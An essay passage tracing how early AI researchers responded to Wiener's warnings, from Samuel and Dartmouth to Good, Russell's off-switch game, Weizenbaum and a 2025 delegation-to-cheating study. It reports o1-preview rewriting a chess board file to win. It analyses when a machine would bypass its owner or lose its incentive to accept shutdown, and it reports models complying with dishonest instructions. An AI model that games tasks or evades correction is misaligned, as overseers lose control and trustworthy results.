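Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "put in", which can mean that the maker caused what the machine did, foresaw it, or would endorse it. A person can do any of these without the others. A father who teaches his daughter to drive helps cause her trip to the coast, but he may not have foreseen it and may not approve.

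Samuel's claim is most convincing as a claim about causes. The checkers program ran entirely on his instructions, but its opponents also influenced its play because it learned from them. Their bad moves often distorted what it learned, and he had to change the learning rule to limit the damage. Outsiders influence a modern language model much more, since it learns from text by millions of people who had no part in designing it.

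If "nothing comes out which has not been put in" means that a maker can foresee whatever the machine will produce, Samuel's own work shows that it is false. Had he known the right weights, he could have typed them in, and the machine would not have needed hours of play to find them. Wiener's claim that machines can be original requires only this failure of foresight. To show that they are dangerous, he must also show that the maker would reject the unforeseen result and that people would find out too late to stop it.

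Samuel argues that a machine poses no threat because its behaviour comes from its programmer. This follows only if the programmer would also endorse that behaviour, but a machine can derive a disastrous method from a decent instruction.

Samuel described a small problem of this kind in a footnote to his 1959 article. His learning test checked whether the program's early scores agreed with its later ones. The program could therefore have passed by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which has nothing to do with playing well. Samuel closed this loophole by forcing the program to include the advantage in pieces in its scores.

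| What the program does | Caused by Samuel? | Foreseen by Samuel? | Endorsed by Samuel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds weights that let it beat him | Yes | Not in detail | Yes |
| Plays to lose, if he reverses a sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts squares, if he leaves the loophole open | Yes | Yes | No |

The table does not include the case that worried Wiener, in which the maker causes a result that they did not foresee and would not endorse. Samuel's program surprised him pleasantly, which may help to explain why he worried so little. But the program could only choose legal moves, so an unpleasant surprise would have meant no more than a lost game.

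### A chess player with access to the files

In February 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, reported that it had asked several AI models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than they were. The models played by typing commands into a computer, which also held the file recording the position of the pieces. OpenAI's model o1-preview sometimes rewrote the file to give itself a winning position, and the engine then resigned.

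The model had met its stated goal of winning, but by a method no chess player would accept. Samuel could reasonably call the trick a subsidiary intention, since people at OpenAI designed the training, people at Palisade wrote the instruction and set up the computer, and the episode can be explained without magic or a rebellious will. Wiener could reply that nobody had told the model to edit the file.

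Whether anyone foresaw the behavior is less clear here than in the case of Samuel, who was programmer, trainer and experimenter all at once. Palisade's researchers were looking for cheating, so they expected something like it, but someone who only wanted a game of chess might not have. The researchers also gave the models a nearly hopeless task and put the file within reach, so the results are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

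Just as Samuel prevented the counting of squares, an engineer could have prevented this trick by keeping the file where the model could not write to it. That works for chess, where the model only needs to send moves. It is harder for an agent meant for general work on a computer, because that work includes editing files.

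## How did early AI researchers respond to Wiener's warnings?

Arthur Samuel was one of the few founders of artificial intelligence (AI) to answer Wiener. Most of his colleagues used some of the technical ideas of Wiener's circle, often learned secondhand, but did not respond to his warnings.

### Nerve cells as logic

The most important of these ideas was a model of the nerve cell, which Wiener did not invent. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and the largely self-taught logician Walter Pitts described a simplified cell that either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory inputs, fired at the previous tick. A cell with two excitatory inputs works as the logical "and" if it needs both signals to fire, and as "or" if it needs only one. A cell with a steady excitatory signal and one inhibitory input works as "not". These three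 kinds of cell are enough to build any formula of elementary logic, and a ring of cells that keep exciting one another can serve as a memory.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) write in *When control meets large language models* that McCulloch and Pitts's networks can in principle carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can. Strictly, a finite network also needs an endless tape to write on. Nosrati and colleagues also recount that Wiener saw the model's importance and invited McCulloch and Pitts to work with him. Pitts moved to MIT in the same year.

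Oliver Selfridge, one of Wiener's students at MIT, belonged to this group and helped prepare the manuscript of *Cybernetics*. In 1958 he described Pandemonium, a design for a program that recognises patterns such as letters. Small subprograms, which he called demons, each measure one feature of the image, such as a horizontal bar. For each letter, another demon computes a weighted sum of these measurements, and the program picks the letter with the highest total. The program then adjusts the weights according to how well it did. Pandemonium thus used feedback to change its own rule, much as Samuel's checkers program did.

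By then Wiener had stopped speaking to McCulloch, Pitts and their younger colleagues. He broke with them abruptly around the end of 1951, at about the time McCulloch was moving to MIT to be near him. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman traced the break to a false accusation his wife made against the younger men, an account they based largely on interviews half a century later. The quarrel had nothing to do with automation, but it separated Wiener from the people best placed to carry his ideas, including his worries, into the new field.

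### Dartmouth and the name

John McCarthy, the mathematician who named artificial intelligence, got the idea for it in 1948 at a symposium on the brain, where speakers compared brains with computers. For years he assumed that they had also discussed intelligent machines. He eventually looked up the proceedings and found no hint of it, he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). In the early 1950s he and Claude Shannon collected papers for a book on automata. McCarthy hoped for papers on machine intelligence, but most contributors wrote about abstract automata.

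McCarthy's next attempt was a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where he taught. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, he and Shannon proposed the idea to Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation in June 1955, and Morison was unsure whether anyone would pay for such a visionary project. The foundation eventually gave $7,500.

McCarthy gave two accounts of the name "artificial intelligence". In 2007 he told the museum that he "had to call it something" and vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. Its concentration on analog feedback, which uses smoothly varying circuits rather than programs that handle symbols, seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a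 guru or to argue with him.

Both accounts are recollections from decades later, and they're compatible, since McCarthy called the escape from cybernetics only one of his reasons. Neither mentions Wiener's warnings. In 1955 those warnings were mostly about employers and rulers, and Wiener didn't publish his article on machines that people cannot stop until 1960. McCarthy was avoiding a method and a difficult colleague, so the name "artificial intelligence" is poor evidence that AI's founders had considered the warnings and rejected them.

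Early AI researchers differed from Wiener in method. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) argued that computers were already powerful enough for a start and that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". McCarthy later claimed that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and John von Neumann had thought in terms of building special machines instead.

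*Intelligence is not Artificial*, a self-published history, lists McCulloch, Ashby, Selfridge and Wiener's former collaborator Julian Bigelow among those who attended the 1956 workshop. It explains Wiener's absence by calling the workshop a reaction against cybernetics, driven mainly by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. This explanation seems doubtful, because the book's own list of attendees includes four cyberneticians, and McCarthy remembered Newell and Simon staying for only a few days.

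Marvin Minsky, another of the organisers, told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him. Minsky knew Wiener and von Neumann, but they had not influenced him because he disagreed with their ideas.

### Burck's survey and Papert's footnote

Wiener died in March 1964. That October, *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a long survey of the fears that computers aroused. Burck opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener had often used, and went on to mass unemployment, machines that outclass people, and people who give up their important decisions to machines. Wiener had written about all of these. Burck quotes Samuel, Minsky, Simon and Selfridge but never mentions Wiener.

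Other people also made some of Wiener's argument. Burck reported a warning by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck replied that experts were already studying the problem, and that a company which left its judgement to a machine would lose easily to smarter competitors. His point about competition holds as long as people judge better than the machine. If the machine's decisions are usually cheaper or better, the company that keeps its people in charge is at a disadvantage.

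Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, briefly discussed Wiener. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had accused AI researchers of boasting, citing among other evidence Wiener's statement that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook moves until some point in the middle game. Papert (1968) pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener conceded that when these machines go wrong they "commit absurdities". Wiener had meant to contrast weak chess programs with strong checkers programs.

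Papert was right about the quotation, but Wiener had exaggerated how well checkers programs played. He said they were better than a master until the endgame, which is hard to believe given the defeats of Samuel's program in 1966.

After defending Wiener, Papert wrote that the incident had no importance because Wiener was "not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". Elsewhere he described Ashby as having contributed to the foundations of cybernetics without working directly on the use of computers, and added in a footnote that the same was true of Wiener. Work on computer programs is a fair test of who can speak for the achievements of AI. Papert did not use it to dismiss Wiener's warnings, since his passage on Wiener is only about chess. It would be a bad reason to ignore them, because they did not depend on Wiener having written a program.

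Papert took the social dangers seriously himself. He expected "grave social and psychological problems" to follow from advanced robots and sympathised with people who felt threatened by them. What angered him was the comfortable belief that computers would never get that far, and here he and Wiener were on the same side. (The AI researcher who came closest to Wiener's position, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, published his main dissent in 1976.)

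### Turing expects the machines to take control

Several people reached conclusions like Wiener's without citing him. Alan Turing did so on a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its workings would teach it, and a mechanic, who was not allowed to teach, would keep it running.

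Turing thought that once this method worked, machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He expected strong opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but said they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

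Turing named Butler as his source and did not mention Wiener, although he and Wiener had met in England in 1947 and talked about cybernetics. Unlike Wiener, he moved straight from machines being cleverer than people to machines being in charge, but an employee could be much cleverer than her employer and still have to do as he says. In another BBC talk that year, Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he remarked only that people would feel humbled even if it worked, and did not ask whether they would know when to do it.

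### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, was more hopeful. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting into a position to think. He would spend hours putting other people's data into comparable form and plotting graphs, then see the answer in a few seconds.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer did the "routinizable work" in between. The two would work together closely enough to handle changing situations without relying on a program fixed in advance.

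Wiener had already made a similar distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, between "know-what", judgement about which purposes to pursue, and "know-how", the skill of achieving them. Licklider regularly attended Wiener's weekly discussion evenings after the war, so he may well have known the idea, but his paper does not cite Wiener. The paper came out in March 1960, two months before Wiener's article in *Science*, so it cannot be a reply to that article.

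The partnership's weak point is the preparatory work, which took up 85% of Licklider's thinking time. A person who has plotted a graph himself knows which readings looked odd and which he threw away. If the computer plots it, he still makes the judgement, but on the basis of choices he has not seen. The master of Wiener's clever slave was in the same position when he could not follow the accounts. Licklider conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

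Licklider also influenced how AI was funded. Around 1960 he argued that the American military was building huge command systems without supporting the basic science behind them. According to McCarthy, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, offered to set up an office to support that science if Licklider would run it, and AI in America grew much faster as a result. AI therefore developed with military funding, which Wiener had refused since the war. This may have made Wiener's views less welcome, though McCarthy does not say so.

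### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came nearest to Wiener's point about purpose. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine would be used to design a better one, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This was a year before Wiener warned in *Science* about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. In 1962 Good added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

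The best-known version of Good's argument appeared in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it.

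"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument shows that improvement would continue but not that it would speed up. Suppose the first machine improves its design by 10 points. If each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total approaches but never exceeds 20 points. If each round gains one and a half times as much, the total grows without limit. The outcome depends on whether the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle.

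A different problem with the proviso is that people would need a docile machine before they could learn from it how to keep it docile, so they would have to solve at least part of the problem without its help. Many people who quote the passage leave the proviso out, according to an extract from a book on AI that appeared on Gizmodo. They also leave out the opening sentence of the paper, where Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

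Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and his famous paragraph does not mention Wiener. This was not unfair, because Wiener had argued that people might lose control of a machine much less intelligent than themselves, and his argument did not involve machines designing their successors.

### Russell and the off switch

Wiener's warning entered mainstream AI research mainly through Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 technical paper by Russell and three colleagues, opens with Wiener's sentence about making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really want. The paper describes it as one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful system has an incorrect objective. Russell used the sentence again in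 *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers.

Russell thinks people can never be as sure as Wiener advised that the purpose they give a machine is the one they want, and that engineers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective. He thinks a machine should aim at whatever people want, start out uncertain about what that is, and learn about it from their behavior.

This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, as the same four researchers worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Wiener's bottle factory can serve as an example. Suppose the machine is considering another batch and estimates an even chance that the owner can sell it. If he can, he gains 10, and if he can't, he loses 6. The machine has three options:

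- Make the batch without asking. The average result is (10 − 6)/2 = 2.
- Switch itself off. The result is 0.
- Announce the plan and let the owner switch it off. He allows the good batch and stops the bad one, so the average is (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

If U is the value of the action to the owner, the average of max(U, 0) is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of U. A machine built to maximise the owner's benefit will therefore let him keep control of the switch.

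The example assumes that the owner always judges correctly. If he makes the wrong choice with probability e, the average from asking him falls to 5 − 8e, which is better than 2 only when e is below 3/8. If he is wrong more often than that, going ahead without him gives a better result by his own standards. The machine also has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain of the outcome. If it is certain the batch will sell, it gains nothing by asking, and loses on average if the owner might stop it by mistake.

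The researchers knew about these limits, and others have found more. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), described cases in which a machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made errors in its model of what people value.

Wiener would probably have asked what determines e. An owner with a week and the sales figures will seldom be wrong about bottles, but someone with half a second to approve a trade he does not understand will do no better than chance, and in this example the machine should then ignore him. Russell's proposal addresses Wiener's worry about purpose rather well but helps much less with his worry about speed.

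### Descent or rediscovery?

Some of the technology behind today's AI descends from cybernetics. McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons led to networks with adjustable connections, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957, and eventually to the large networks behind today's language models. Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader claim in 2018. In a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, he wrote that Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to dominate under McCarthy's terminology. He meant that statistics, pattern recognition and control had prevailed over McCarthy's logic. He was right about the methods, though many of the statisticians and engineers who made them work owed Wiener little directly.

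Researchers in 2026 still cite Wiener for his methods. Nosrati and colleagues' history credits him with making feedback the basis of self-regulating systems but does not mention his warnings. They describe the training of language models on human ratings as a control loop, with the model as the system being steered, the ratings as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. The comparison is helpful, but this training usually steers the model towards a score predicted by a second model, which has learned from the ratings. A model can raise that score without doing what the raters wanted, just as Wiener's war-game machine could win on points without doing what its users wanted. Chin and colleagues, also writing in 2026, come closer to Wiener's concern by using cybernetics to ask when people have lost control of AI.

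Turing, Licklider and Good did not build on Wiener's warnings, and theirs look much more like a rediscovery. People in the field often did not read one another. Turing argued in a 1950 paper that machine intelligence was a matter of programming, but when McCarthy asked a panel of pioneers, probably in 1979, who had read it early in their work, nobody had. Russell's method of inferring what someone wants from what they do also has sources other than Wiener. It goes back to economics and to a problem the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed in 1964, working out what goal an existing controller is best suited to. Russell opened his paper with a quotation from Wiener's article, but he could probably have made the same proposal if Wiener had never written it.

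The quotation itself is some evidence for this. Wiener originally wrote that people might be unable to interfere with a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". Russell's version replaces this explanation with an ellipsis.

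## Why do people hand their decisions to machines?

In 1960 Wiener explained how people might lose control of a machine, but he said little about why they would give it their decisions. Wiener (1964) turned to their motives in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, which discusses machines that learn and machines that reproduce themselves, and then the "moral traps" he expected his generation to fall into.

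### The gadget worshiper

Wiener used the name "gadget worshiper" for a kind of engineer, or manager of engineers, who admires machines because they lack human limitations. Such a man is impatient with people because they are slow and hard to predict. Wiener thought you could recognise him by the subordinates he chooses, who are meek and hard-working but usually ineffective once he stops directing them. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do some of their work without talking back, or giving him even "a questioning glance" if he is planning something shady. Wiener knew the type best from American business but said communist countries had it too.

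The gadget worshiper may also want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision. Wiener thought people do this by leaving the decision to chance, to superiors whose policies they cannot question, or to a device they do not fully understand but presume to be objective. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case, and took his examples from outside engineering. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, told an Israeli court in 1961 that he had followed orders. Officers give a firing squad some blank cartridges among the live ones. Wiener expected the official who starts the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in the same way.

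If one rifle in a five-man firing squad holds a blank, each soldier can tell himself that he may well have killed nobody, even though together they have certainly killed the prisoner. A programmer and a manager can avoid feeling responsible for a decision in much the same way, if she says that she only wrote the rule and he says that he only applied it.

The sailors' case is different because drawing lots is a fair way to choose when nobody has a better claim to live, and nobody pretends that the straws are wise. Eichmann excused himself by blaming other people, whom a court could have tried, but an official who blames a computer is blaming something no court can punish. The blame may then fall on nobody unless someone looks for the people who bought and programmed the computer.

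### Know-how and know-what

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener tells of a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the engineer did not much care about the music. He loved the mechanism and its inventor's clever solutions to the difficulties of producing music. Wiener thought this attitude was fine in a high-school student, but he was less happy to see it in a man on whom the country's cultural future depended.

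Wiener thought most Americans, like the engineer, had plenty of know-how but little know-what, or judgement about purposes. He expected them to accept a machine's decisions because of the skill behind them, without asking much about the principles. He warned that anyone who threw his responsibility onto a machine in this way would find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

Gadget-minded people also hope that machines will save them from difficult thinking. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener called this "palpably false". A person doing a job herself can look a little way ahead, start, and deal with new difficulties as they come up. Someone who builds a machine to do the whole job has to foresee the difficulties before it starts. Automation therefore requires more know-what, Wiener's term for knowing what our purposes should be, and requires it earlier. This applies mainly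 to machines that nobody can inspect or correct along the way. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle by which he could take over.

### What Wiener would give the computer

Wiener's policy was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer the rest. He equally disliked gadget worshipers and people who considered any mechanical aid to thought degrading. He wanted an unprejudiced study of systems that combine people and machines.

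Wiener had helped to design an artificial hand. A man who loses a hand at the wrist keeps most of the muscles that used to move it. When he tenses them, they still produce small electrical signals, which a circuit can amplify to drive motors in the artificial hand. He decides what to pick up, and the motors do the gripping. Pressure gauges in the fingers can send signals back to vibrators on his skin, so that he has some sense of what he is touching and notices at once if it is slipping.

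Translation was harder, because no formal rule can determine whether a machine has translated well. Wiener proposed a partial test in which one machine would translate English into Danish, a second would translate the result back, and an English reader would judge whether it still matched the original. He had more faith in an expert who would correct the machine as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. Instead of finishing a translation, the machine could also offer many versions of each sentence for the expert to choose from. He thought the machine might eventually work alone, apart from an occasional refresher course.

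He felt even more strongly about medicine. A machine might pick out facts for a doctor to use in a diagnosis, but one that completed the diagnosis by itself would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

The principle behind these proposals remains more convincing than the technical argument for them. Wiener still based that argument partly on the bulk of computers, as he had in 1952, and his added claim that they could do little with vague material such as poems is no longer true. He also did not discuss a weakness in the method: an expert who only selects among the machine's sentences cannot select one it never produced, and after some years of this she may not think of it herself.

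### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to similar worries through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations in English. It searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If someone typed "I am very unhappy these days", the program could replace "I am" with "How long have you been". This required no understanding of unhappiness. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks back into questions, a role in which knowing nothing about the world seems natural.

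The teaching notes in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* list the reactions to the program ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and others believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. After a few exchanges with ELIZA, his secretary asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum took her request for privacy as evidence that the program kept up an illusion of understanding. This is weak evidence, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody thinks a diary understands them. The therapists' reaction seems more telling, since they had professional reasons to know what was missing. The historian Sarasin (2022) finds it odd that Weizenbaum described reason as surrendering its power to the computer, since ELIZA could do only what his own programming skill allowed and so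 displayed the power of human reason.

### Deciding, choosing and obeying

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's short summary of the same name. Deciding is calculation, which people can in principle program, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion. Weizenbaum concluded that computers should never make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

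Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel that a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed scattering landmines widely instead. Their question was whether to do such things to people at all, which is close to Wiener's know-what. They answered a question about method instead.

Weizenbaum also argued that people come to obey large computer systems because nobody understands them. Many programmers add to such a system over the years, and some leave. Eventually no one knows which rules it follows, and no one dares to change it much in case it stops working. People still act on its results. Wiener had worried about machines too fast to understand in time, but Weizenbaum's systems might be impossible to understand even with unlimited time.

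People could distrust a machine they do not understand, so ignorance alone does not explain why they obey it. Fear of blame probably explains part of their obedience. Suppose a bank clerk thinks it 70% likely that the computer has wrongly refused a loan. If she overrules it and is mistaken, she takes all the blame. If she follows it and it is mistaken, she takes perhaps a tenth, because everybody follows it. Her expected share of blame is 0.3 for overruling and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for following, so even a clerk who does not worship gadgets would refuse the loan, although she thinks that this is probably wrong.

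Weizenbaum's most striking example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia, in which officials used Pentagon computers to turn true reports of air strikes into false ones. He reported that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's senior military officer, later complained that they had become slaves to the computers. But people had ordered the falsification, so the case is better evidence that Moorer blamed the computers than that the computers were in control.

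### What computers should not do

Weizenbaum thought people should not undertake two kinds of computer projects. He found the first kind obscene in themselves, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, or replacing people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love. He included psychotherapy in this group, and he was appalled that John McCarthy had once argued for computers as judges. He opposed the second kind because of side effects that nobody could fully foresee or undo, especially if the projects met no pressing need.

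Weizenbaum's example of the second sort was automatic speech recognition. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) explained that the military sponsor of this research saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and that he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping. Newspapers had reported in 1975 that the National Security Agency was using computers to sort nearly all the cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. He believed the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet follow speech. His fear was reasonable, but speech recognition has also let blind people write letters and deaf people read what others are saying, and a ban would have been a considerable loss to them.

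### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it "moralistic and incoherent" and attributed it partly to the politics of the New Left, which Weizenbaum thought an indecent way to argue. McCarthy also had a good objection. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he asked how obscenity was defined and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing it. Researchers cannot follow a prohibition that rests on one man's disgust, and McCarthy feared that people who wanted the power to approve or forbid research would use such a prohibition.

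McCarthy proposed judging computer psychotherapy like any other treatment, by whether it works and what harm it does. He did not support any existing program and thought the work premature. Weizenbaum objected that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities.

That answer left McCarthy and Weizenbaum closer than they sounded. McCarthy had accepted that a treatment that damages the person is no cure, and Weizenbaum mainly feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as objects. Weizenbaum said it would "necessarily" do so but gave no evidence. A trial could look for this effect. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a trial in which 210 adults either used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or were put on a waiting list. Among Therabot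 users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average. That is encouraging by McCarthy's standard, though a waiting list is a weak comparison. A trial of 210 people could hardly settle Weizenbaum's larger claim that machine therapy would change what a whole culture thinks a human being is.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy also argued about whether a computer could understand people. Weizenbaum set no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but held that its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs because it would not grow up as people do. McCarthy pointed to people who can neither see nor hear but still form views of the world much like everybody else's. His example shows that people can manage with far less sensory information than one might suppose, but these people also have human bodies and families, which a computer does not.

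McCarthy's best point was that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a Defense Department computer model and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions and not in rationality. This is surely right if somebody can find the assumptions, but nobody can in the kind of system that Weizenbaum described.

Other AI researchers were kinder to Weizenbaum's book. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, praised McCarthy's review but found important concerns behind the "shrill accusations". Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who weren't alarmed by the book could use it to sharpen their moral criteria.

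### When deferring is reasonable

Bruce Buchanan had a practical interest in the question, because he was helping to build MYCIN, a program at Stanford that recommended treatments for serious infections. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of it on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the proposed treatments without knowing which came from the program. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time, and those of five Stanford experts between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. A junior doctor who followed MYCIN on such a case would have had good reason to think it more likely to be right than she was, and she could ask it to show the rules it had used, so she would not have been evading anything. Ignoring it to protect her pride would have been worse. Weizenbaum, who said a lot about what computers lack, said rather little about the patients whom human judgement harms.

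Accuracy does not settle everything, however. Suppose that a program puts a patient's chance of bacterial meningitis at 10%. If missing the disease is r times as bad as treating someone who does not have it, the doctor should treat whenever the probability is above

1/(1 + r)

If r is 19, the threshold is 5% and she should treat. If r is 4, the threshold is 20% and she should not. The program may have the know-how to estimate the probability far better than she can, but accuracy about infections cannot determine r. Choosing r takes know-what, because it depends on how much she and the patient mind each kind of mistake. A program that prints only "no treatment needed" relies on somebody's value of r, and she may have adopted that person's judgement without noticing.

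Deferring about r can be reasonable too. A hospital might discuss the question openly and set one figure for everybody, which could be fairer than letting it depend on how nervous each doctor is. Deferring becomes evasion when people use the machine so that nobody has to defend the figure. One way to tell is whether someone would still follow the device if she could not use it as an excuse. The junior doctor would, but the bank clerk, who thought the refusal was probably wrong, would not.

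This test works less well on oneself, because people who want an excuse are easily convinced by the device. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people may also follow a machine out of habit or misplaced trust, without thinking about blame.

### Thirteen experiments on cheating

Wiener said that the wish to shift responsibility was hard to prove in a concrete case. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, came closer by measuring how people behave when a machine can do something dishonest for them. They ran 13 experiments, most of them based on a game in which a participant rolls a die in private ten times and reports the results, earning one cent for each point. An honest player makes 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a six makes 60.

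In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or gave instructions to a machine that reported for them. The second study had 801 people, who could choose whether to use the machine. Among those who did, the results were nearly the same as in the first:

| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | about 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
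| The participant picked example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, she only has to ask for some profit, and the machine determines what to report falsely. People cheated more when they had to specify less. The dial may exaggerate this effect a little, because five of its seven settings lay between the two ends, so someone who picked a middle setting without much thought had asked for some cheating.

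Another result of the second study fits Wiener less well. About half of the participants handed over the task however they had to give the instructions, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague. People apparently used moral cover when they had it but did not seek it out, at least when only 25 cents was at stake. The researchers also asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern, so the motive is still inferred from behaviour.

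In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human assistant and for an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the person to. The researchers paid 975 human assistants to follow the instructions, and most of those told to cheat fully refused. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. A fourth study, in which people reported income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, found a similar but smaller gap. Across the two studies, human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, and the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

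These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Adding a warning also reduced the cheating, but a general reminder about honesty did much less than a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, attached to the user's own instructions. Such specific prohibitions are hard to write in advance for every task. Without added warnings, the models therefore fit fairly well the gadget worshiper's idea of a perfect subordinate, who never gives a questioning glance. In a further experiment, people who could choose an assistant by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

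Still, 74% of the participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

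## Did cybernetics promote the kind of control Wiener feared?

Wiener blamed generals, managers and gadget worshipers for the misuse of machines. Some later writers put part of the blame on cybernetics itself, because people who learn to describe a pilot or a worker as a feedback system may find it natural to control him. Others thought cybernetics was only a symptom of something larger.

### From the enemy pilot to everyone else

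Peter Galison's case starts from the anti-aircraft predictor. In a 1994 article, he argued that the Allies pictured their enemies in different ways. Propaganda portrayed the Japanese as subhuman, while bomber crews several miles up hardly pictured the people below. Wiener pictured a cool, rational opponent whose moves an engineer could calculate. Wiener and Bigelow wrote that a pilot forcing his aircraft through a manoeuvre "behaves like a servo-mechanism", a device that corrects itself by feedback.

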